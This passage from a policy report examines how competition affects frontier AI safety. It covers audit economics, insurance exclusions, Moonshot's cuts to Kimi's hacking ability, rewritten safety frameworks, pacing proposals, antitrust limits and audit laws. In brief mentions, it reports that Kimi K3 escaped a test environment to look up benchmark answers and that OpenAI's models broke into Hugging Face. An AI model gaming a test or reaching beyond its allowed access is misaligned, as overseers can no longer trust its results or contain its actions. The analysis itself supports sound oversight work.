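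Courts can narrow this gap by imposing new liability. Moving existing liability from the businesses to the developer doesn't change safety, because the developer raises its fee to match. New liability increases safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the product less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in it.

### The commercial case for audits

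Customers can't see how much safety work a developer has done. Brundage and colleagues warn that this leads to adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for safety work while careless ones spend less and make the same claims.

Suppose an accident costs a business customer $1 million, and happens each year to 2 per cent of customers using a careful developer's model and 6 per cent of those using a careless developer's model. The careful model is worth $40,000 more to each customer and costs $30,000 more to provide. If half of developers are careful but buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay at most $20,000 more for any model than for one they know is careless. Careless developers receive that premium too, and it doesn't cover a careful developer's extra costs.

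An audit would solve the problem if it cost $1,000 per customer and every careless developer failed it. The careful developer could then charge the full $40,000 extra and keep $9,000 after spending $31,000 on care and the audit. But if half of the careless developers pass, an audited model is worth only about $26,700 extra, which doesn't cover that spending. The scheme stops working once more than about 29 per cent of careless developers pass. Buyers may not notice that the audit is lax, and then a careless developer that passes profits from looking safe.

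Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to spare each buyer from having to investigate the developer, and to help a company prove in court that it took reasonable care. They compare these audits with the work of product-testing laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories, whose certificates manufacturers pay for because some buyers avoid untested goods. A company also has reason to want its rivals audited, since one disaster can damage a whole industry. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, hurt operators that had done nothing wrong.

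Miles Brundage now runs AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes such audits. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that Brundage expects customers, insurers and investors to ask for them. Large companies could demand an audit before buying a model. Insurers could require one before covering AI developers, or before insuring companies that depend on AI against interruptions to their business. Investors could ask for one before investing a large sum. Shareholders could sue a publicly listed developer if it had skipped audits and an accident then sank its share price.

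These are predictions, and some of the people making them would benefit if they came true. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer, has donated to AVERI, and two of its staff are among the many co-authors of the audit proposal. Brundage and colleagues themselves doubt that markets will be enough. Some developers sell little or nothing to businesses, and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners.

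### What buyers, insurers and courts have done so far

There is little public evidence that business customers insist on independent audits of frontier developers, though anecdotes about nervous buyers are easy to find. Contract terms are mostly private, and nobody has published how many contracts require an audit or how much an audit affects the price.

The evidence on insurers is much clearer, and it mostly shows them avoiding the risk. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of exclusions for generative AI in force in August, and no policy from the regulated "admitted" market to replace the lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Many other policies don't mention AI, which leaves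 room for disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

Erin Kenneally says in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies haven't bought separate AI cover either. She has a reason to emphasise the gap in cover, because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, but the number of exclusions also suggests there is one.

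An exclusion can make a business more careful, because it now bears its own losses. In Tsoy's terms, *b* goes up. But an insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to ask for an audit of the model.

Even if the insurance market worked well, it might not fund much extra testing time. Suppose using an audited model saves each business $20,000 a year in premiums, and the developer captures half of that through higher fees. A year of these extra fees from 60 customers would cover a basic audit at the top of Brundage and colleagues' price range, $600,000. But in the middle case from the earlier estimate, each day of delay costs $42 million in revenue, so covering one extra day of testing would take 4,200 customers.

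Insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to work better for everyday accidents in the use of AI than for the uncertain dangers of developing frontier models.

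The prospectus shows a developer bearing some legal costs. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, that the company has promised some parties uncapped compensation, and that insurance for its directors is getting more expensive. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Because it concerned copyright, it is little evidence of how a court would treat a safety failure.

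It is unclear whether an audit would help a developer in court. It could show that the company took care, but it could also show that the company knew about a danger and released the model anyway. A lawyer who worries about that may advise against commissioning an audit or keeping a detailed written report. Developers have a legal incentive to commission audits only if a judge would view skipping an audit as worse than failing to act on its findings.

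Sales figures do not clearly show that customers punish unsafe conduct. OpenAI said its enterprise revenue rate doubled in the quarter when it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But a strong new model came out in September, so revenue might have grown faster without the breach. OpenAI also had no listed shares whose price could fall. The episode suggests only that any loss of customers was small compared with the gain from a better product.

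### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

In October 2026 the Beijing developer Moonshot AI gave up some measurable ability in its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as it prepared to publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice environments used in later training, while keeping general coding skills.

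Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over its previous model. That was enough to move K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, which fits the company's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But that aim is relative to what other developers have released, so if a rival published a model that solved 95 per cent of the tasks, Moonshot could release the uncut version without breaking its word.

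The released model is still good at hacking. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 of June 2026 on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they would need the unmodified version to confirm how much ability Moonshot removed. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the company's account unusually frank for a launch announcement.

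Customer demand is the least likely motive for Moonshot AI's cuts to the model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* leads with coding, 3D design and financial research, and the model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Moonshot therefore seems to have given up little that most of its customers pay for, though some security firms would probably have preferred the uncut model.

Government pressure fits the timing better. A week before the launch, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with limits on tools that find software flaws. The proposal came too late to have prompted the filtering, which Moonshot had to do before or during training, but the company may have known it was coming. The White House had also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused it of training Kimi K3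 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* recounts.

Sincere concern about misuse would also explain the decision. In August, Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, which could have worried Moonshot's staff as well as outsiders. The evidence doesn't show whether Moonshot wanted to prevent harm or to avoid trouble with governments. In either case, Moonshot chose what to remove, how to measure it and what to publish, so any reward it gets is for being or appearing safer, not for being independently checked.

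### Learning from release

Some advocates of early release argue that waiting is itself unsafe, because developers learn about risks mainly from real use. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice once in 10,000 conversations. A test of 5,000 conversations has a 39 per cent chance of catching the fault. After release, with a million conversations a day, it would appear about 100 times on the first day.

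Delaying deployment also harms people, such as a patient who would have got a better diagnosis. Moonshot makes this argument for open weights, which it says help organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including neglected older systems.

The argument is strongest when a developer can reverse the release, notices harm quickly, and can count on the damage staying small in the meantime. The invented cases below show how much these conditions matter. In each, a month's delay withholds $50 million of benefits, and the extra testing would certainly reveal the flaw.

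| | Bad refund advice from a hosted chatbot | Hidden hacking ability in a hosted model | The same ability in open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per month | $150,000 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Time until the damage stops | 3 days | 3 months | 24 months |
| Total damage | $15,000 | $150 million | $1.2 billion |
| Chance of a flaw that would justify the delay | Never justified | 33% | 4% |

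The hidden ability causes the same damage each month in both models, but a developer can withdraw only the hosted one. Baptista notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights is also less able to monitor how people use the model or to update its safeguards. It may therefore learn less from an open release. The Decoder reports that UK AISI has called the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

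Even the reversible cases are more complicated when a product harms people who don't use it. Customers who try a new chatbot accept some risk in return for using it, but bystanders have not, and they may never complain to the developer about their losses. Society can learn from disasters as well as small failures, but people suffer terribly in the process. Brundage and colleagues recount that the United States began to require approval of medicines before sale only after one killed more than 100 people in 1937.

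In a staged release, a developer can start with a few customers on its own servers, watch what happens and widen access later. This limits the damage while still allowing the developer to learn some of what a full release would teach it. The public benefits only if the developer shares what it learns, and a company that finds an embarrassing fault may prefer to fix it quietly. Evaluators with access to the company's incident records could tell others what to look for.

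Closed releases can also give early warning of what open models will be able to do. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If someone tests each closed model and publishes what it can do, defenders have about that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

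## How competition changes companies' voluntary safety promises

A developer that releases a model in stages can also promise to stop under certain conditions. Frontier developers publish such promises in a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which tests and safeguards apply as their models become more capable. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three have since added exceptions for what their rivals might do.

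### Why a promise the company can rewrite is weak

A company makes a safety promise when keeping it requires little, before any model has triggered it. Once keeping the promise would reduce sales, the company can change the wording.

In the middle case of the earlier estimate, a four-week delay cost about $1.2 billion in revenue. A company that secretly broke its promise to avoid that loss, with a 20 per cent chance of exposure, would gain on average unless exposure cost it about $6 billion or more. If outside evaluators raised the chance of exposure to 80 per cent, a cost of $1.5 billion would be enough to deter it. But a company that publicly amends its framework beforehand hasn't broken its promise and faces only criticism.

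A promise is more credible if outsiders can see when it applies. A company that promises to pause when a model is "dangerous" can decide for itself what counts as dangerous, which is harder if the trigger is a set score on a published test. Outsiders must also be able to check what the company then did. Finally, something must deter the company from breaking or weakening the promise, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the need to get someone else's consent. Anthropic's original policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trust had no veto. Rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a promise that the company can withdraw, so such a promise loses much of the benefit that commitment has in the models of AI races.

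Rigid triggers also have a drawback, because the tests behind them can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated thresholds for replacing a junior researcher, but none of the employees surveyed thought it could do the job. A policy that nobody could revise might have stopped the company because of a bad test. It is therefore reasonable for companies to have some freedom to revise their policies, and the reasons they state for each revision matter.

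### How three companies rewrote their frameworks

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the release of a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

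OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's release would raise the danger for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Refusing to help criminals does less good if they can already get the same help from another model. It still does some good, because a second unguarded model would give them a backup if the first developer withdrew its model.

In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it would put deployment or development on hold, or add other protections, if a model approached a dangerous ability before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others did the same. The argument is strongest for security against theft, since protecting one company's model achieves little if thieves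 can steal a similar one elsewhere. Not every revision loosened the framework. A third version, in September 2025, extended it to cover large-scale use of models inside the company and models that manipulate people.

Anthropic changed its promise the most. In 2023 it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk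 of catastrophe was significant.

The company said it made the change because its capability thresholds had been harder to apply than expected, the US government had become less interested in safety rules, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements by itself. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but denied that the company had made a U-turn.

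| Company | Earlier promise | Exception or replacement | Was competition a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release only if the remaining risk is "medium" or lower (2023) | May lower safeguards after a rival's unsafe release, subject to conditions (April 2025) | Rivals' safeguards, but not lost sales |
| Google DeepMind | Hold deployment or development, or add protections, if safeguards aren't ready (2024) | Adoption may depend on what other developers do (February 2025) | Rivals' safeguards, but not lost sales |
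| Anthropic | Pause or delay if safeguards aren't ready (2023) | Delay if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe (February 2026) | Yes, although it cited the effect on safety, not on revenue |

None of the three companies gave market share as a reason. Anthropic argued that a careful company must keep up to have any influence, but a company afraid of losing customers would act the same way, so readers can't tell from the wording alone which motive mattered more. Anthropic also accepted new duties that wouldn't slow it down much, including regular risk reports, some of them reviewed by outsiders. The review in which METR criticised the company's staff survey came out of this process. Anthropic therefore committed to more disclosure while weakening a promise about what it would build. Disclosure is easier to check, but a company can still proceed after disclosing a danger.

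The exceptions could also weaken each other. A single careless developer is enough to activate OpenAI's exception, and OpenAI then only has to keep its safeguards stronger than that developer's. A company that publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot did, might count as such a developer if OpenAI judged that the company's safeguards weren't comparable to its own. OpenAI's duty to announce the change is valuable because outsiders could at least dispute that judgment.

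### Evidence that competition can improve promises

Amodei argues that companies also compete to be safer, a process he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

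The spread of safety frameworks fits this account, since two rivals published their own within eight months of Anthropic's. But governments were asking for such policies at the same time, and the exceptions spread just as fast. Anthropic's footnote, Google DeepMind's condition and OpenAI's provision all appeared between October 2024 and April 2025, so companies may copy each other's exceptions as well as their promises.

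The evidence from recruitment comes from Amodei himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, and that this would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. He still thinks the effects are usually good. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

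### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He also wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are safe, not halting training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when AI above a given level of ability gets built.

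Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic committed only to the first step. This makes commercial sense, since a company would lose little market share by hosting evaluators but could lose a lot by slowing down alone.

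Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing its stock listing when Amodei wrote his essay. A company in the lead might like a rule that keeps every company in its current position. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, whose companies were behind Anthropic, also responded favourably, which is hard to explain if the plan only protected Anthropic's lead.

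Other offers to slow down also depended on rivals. Lawfare quotes a statement in which one market-leading developer wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that Anthropic has floated a global mechanism for a pause, which would require the leading companies to take part and credible proof that they had slowed. A summary by Fudan University gives the usual reasoning, which is that a company that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he doubted Anthropic's call was genuine. A company risks little by making a conditional offer if nobody expects the condition to be met, so the offer's value depends on whether the company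 also helps to build the means of verification.

### The White House Accord

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, accepting some joint obligations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei credits it with recommending steps similar to embedded evaluation.

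The accord has an advantage over a single company's framework because six rivals signed it together, so none of them has to bear the cost of an audit that the others can avoid. But it sets no limit on speed, and because it is voluntary, a company that ignores it risks mainly its reputation and its relations with the government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

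### Two companies that did slow down

OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause. He later told a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare for new abilities. The pause shows that a developer under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes stop. But Altman attributed it to a security emergency, not to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would keep a promise that hurt its business when nothing had yet gone wrong.

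Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence on that point. The company moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that no incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay. He also announced that Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

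These costly actions are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. But Anthropic was arguably leading the race, which was one of the two conditions under which it still promised to delay after the February revision. It is unknown whether it would do the same if it were in third place.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the day the safety delay was announced, having fallen below their $83 listing price the week before, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading can't separate the effect of the delay from that of other news, but it does show that a share price doesn't always fall after a safety delay.

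Anthropic's other new commitment is easier to revise. For the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research has that aim, and Amodei calls the wait an experiment. He wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Asking for a longer wait by law than it accepts alone fits the racing models, because a company loses less market share when its competitors must wait too.

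Critics wanted more than temporary measures even before the November announcement. After an earlier change of pace at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He optimistically assumes that six more model generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

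### Why six weeks might become two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The forecasters compare when capabilities arrive with and without a policy, under a wide range of assumptions. They think the model slightly underestimates this effect.

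Delaying a new model slows research only slightly, because research continues in the meantime. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's research would go 6 per cent faster with a new model than with its current one. If the new model arrives 42 days late, the company loses 6 per cent of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. The postponed training run can also use any better methods researchers find during the delay.

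Competition can further reduce how much one company's delay postpones the first dangerous system, because the fastest developer determines when that system appears. If Anthropic were two weeks ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay by Anthropic could postpone the system by at most two weeks. If a rival were already ahead, Anthropic's delay wouldn't postpone it at all unless the rival slowed down too.

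A wait before using each new model has a larger effect, since it applies again and again and the lost time accumulates. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate when superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive:

| Policy | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automatable | Superintelligence |
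|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait only) |

The first two columns show Lifland's medians. For the longer wait, he uses the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes and assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

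Both sets of estimates rest on the same model, so they don't confirm each other. If AI contributes less to research than the model assumes, new AI models matter less to the pace of progress and the estimates would change. Lifland also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time for an international agreement, so he judges Anthropic's measures against a much more ambitious goal.

Amodei's main stated purpose for the delay was to make the next model harder to steal and better aligned. Six weeks of work on that could be worth a lot even if it barely postpones dangerous capabilities. Judged only by postponement, the delay looks far too expensive. On the earlier assumptions, it might cost Anthropic about $1.4 billion in revenue, or roughly $500 million to $700 million for each day of postponement.

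### What antitrust law allows

If one company's delay achieves little, the obvious alternative is for companies to delay together, but that could be illegal. Amodei says some forms of coordination that would help are "legally challenging" and need government support.

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may usually postpone its own product, but competitors that agree to postpone theirs jointly limit what customers can buy, and a court could treat them as a cartel. A company that loses a private antitrust suit normally has to pay three times the damage it caused.

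A safety motive isn't a reliable defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful.

There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements between companies to slow down, because they can also delay work that makes a product safer or keep smaller rivals out. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled.

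Even a public offer to pause for safety carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the marketing company Valassis, whose chief executive had used a public call with analysts to invite a rival to end a price war. A safety pause is very different, but a cautious lawyer would still want to check the wording of the offer.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that collaborations should be judged by whether they harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Companies that share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour would probably pass this test. A joint pause, which Lawfare calls the sharpest form of the problem, restricts output on purpose, so its defenders would have to show that avoiding a disaster benefits consumers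 more than the delay harms them.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies from coordinating on safety even if they would win in court. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry into the subject in February 2026. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

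A March 2026 article in Lawfare goes further and presents proposals for safe harbours, rules that would protect companies from antitrust claims if they keep within set limits. Existing American law offers several patterns:

- **Advance review.** Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter doesn't stop private lawsuits.
- **Limited damages.** Under a law for joint research and standard-setting, participants that register pay only the actual damage if they lose. This would suit shared safety tests better than a pause.
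- **Approved agreements.** Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor agreements between competitors that serve national defence and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims. This is the closest match for a pause, but it needs an administration that wants one.

The White House Accord doesn't provide this protection, because official encouragement alone doesn't exempt an agreement from antitrust law. A safe harbour for a pause would also need an end date and a ban on discussing prices or customers. Without these limits, Karpf's objection would be stronger, because the companies would be regulating themselves with legal protection.

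Antitrust law explains at most part of the industry's hesitation. It didn't prevent Anthropic from delaying its training run or OpenAI from pausing after the breach, and no company needs a rival's agreement to give evaluators access. The law also generally allows competitors to lobby together, so Anthropic and OpenAI can jointly ask Congress for a speed limit, even though agreeing on one between themselves would be legally risky.

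## How competition shapes laws on independent checking

A law can bind every frontier developer at once, so a careful company would no longer lose business by being the only one to slow down. But developers also advise the officials who write such laws, and sometimes offer them a draft. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, Connecticut and California set up schemes for private verifiers, and members of Congress proposed a national system. OpenAI supported most of these measures, and Anthropic put forward its own. Whether this support is good depends on what the rules require developers to do.

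### What the rules require

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. The table compares the main American rules with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A dash means that the rule doesn't itself require a check.

| Rule | Who must undergo a check | Who does it | Who selects and pays | How often | Who sees the result | Start |
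|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign, for models that pose "systemic risk" | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer | For each such model | EU AI Office; sometimes a public summary | August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | A competent third party with no financial stake in the developer | Developer | Yearly | State officials and the public, with redactions | January 2028 |
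| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs that the state designates | Developer, if it wants a check | — | — | January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but AI auditors must register | — | — | — | — | Registration by 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Up to five IVOs that the state approves | Developer, if it wants a check | — | — | Enacted May 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill), compliance audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A third party with no financial stake in the developer | Developer | Yearly | Commerce Department; the public, with redactions | One year after enactment |
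| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | An IVO that the Commerce Department licenses | Developer | At least every six months | Commerce Department; the public, with redactions | One year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence |

The European code's exceptions apply to a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and to a developer that searched for a qualified evaluator but found none. The FRONTIER Act was still in a House committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

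The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues also list it as enacted that month. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from August 2026, is out of date in reporting that the bill failed. It also describes a stronger incentive, a shield against lawsuits for developers that met an accredited body's standards. The bill's author mentions no such shield in a summary of the signed law, Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and calls the scheme voluntary. Connecticut offers a smaller legal reward than that shield, since an IVO's certificate can help a company in court without fully protecting it.

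Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the only American statute in the table that forces a developer to undergo a check. It makes each large developer publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to assess whether the developer followed it. The auditor reviews the company's internal controls but doesn't decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents, and it sends the state a redacted version of the audit report.

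The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further for the largest companies. An IVO would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, including those for models that only its staff use. It would have a legal right to access the records, systems and employees it reasonably needs. It would send its full report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the report before the government saw it. The developer could redact the public version, but the department could review a redaction that an official thought too broad. METR had none of these legal rights when Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from its November study.

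None of the American rules makes a developer wait for an outside check before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish its own risk assessment on launch day. A developer that releases a new model every few months might release two between an IVO's reports. If the IVO decided that a new model had invalidated its earlier findings, it would have seven days to report, but customers might already be using the model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that Altman had urged lawmakers in June to reject approvals before release and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead. The bill gives the department emergency powers beyond testing but, as he wanted, doesn't require approval before release.

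The fines are small by industry standards. A developer that broke the FRONTIER Act's assessment rules would pay up to $1 million a day, whereas a delayed release would lose it about $42 million a day in revenue, based on the middle case of the earlier estimate. In Illinois the maximum is $3 million per violation, according to the Daily Herald. A court could also order a developer to comply with the federal act, and an order would probably worry executives more than the fine.

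The FRONTIER Act's safety standard is also easier to meet than it sounds, because a developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another month of work would halve the risk and postpone $1 billion of benefits, society would gain $4 billion from waiting, but the IVO couldn't call the month necessary under that standard. Commerce could ask for more through its rules on what a framework must contain.

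The bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths and serious injuries that their wilful misconduct caused. That lowers the penalty for leniency. But an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. For a firm with no other business, losing the licence could be as bad as losing a lawsuit.

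### How companies influence a law's wording

The clearest case of legislators dropping an audit requirement is California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. TechCrunch reported that September that legislators had removed a clause requiring third-party audits, and that technology companies had fought such clauses in other bills. A month earlier, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, had written to Governor Gavin Newsom about letting federal and international frameworks count towards compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). This sequence doesn't prove that company lobbying led to the removal, because legislators had other reasons to want a simpler bill.

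Illinois brought audits back a year later with SB 315, which passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate with "the backing of AI companies" (Governing, 2026). Before the vote, lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. According to the Daily Herald, the changes clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect company secrets. Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens couldn't sue under the act. The clearer audit rules improve the law. The extra year mainly helps developers, although it also gives auditors time to hire people who understand frontier models.

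The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law includes independent audits. Lehane's letter contains a similar idea without that condition.

Officials also depend on developers because few people outside the companies know how frontier models work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* says that OpenAI published a complete plan for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill. A legislator with two technology staff would find such a proposal very useful, and would then be editing a company's text instead of drafting a new one.

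Companies may see more of a draft law than the public does. Semafor reported that frontier developers and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff comments on an unreleased Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Disagreements with Anthropic then put the bill on hold, according to Newsquawk, which cited unnamed sources from the news site Punchbowl. This evidence is thin and doesn't establish whether Anthropic wanted a weaker or stronger bill. If the report is right, a company that the bill would regulate was able to delay it.

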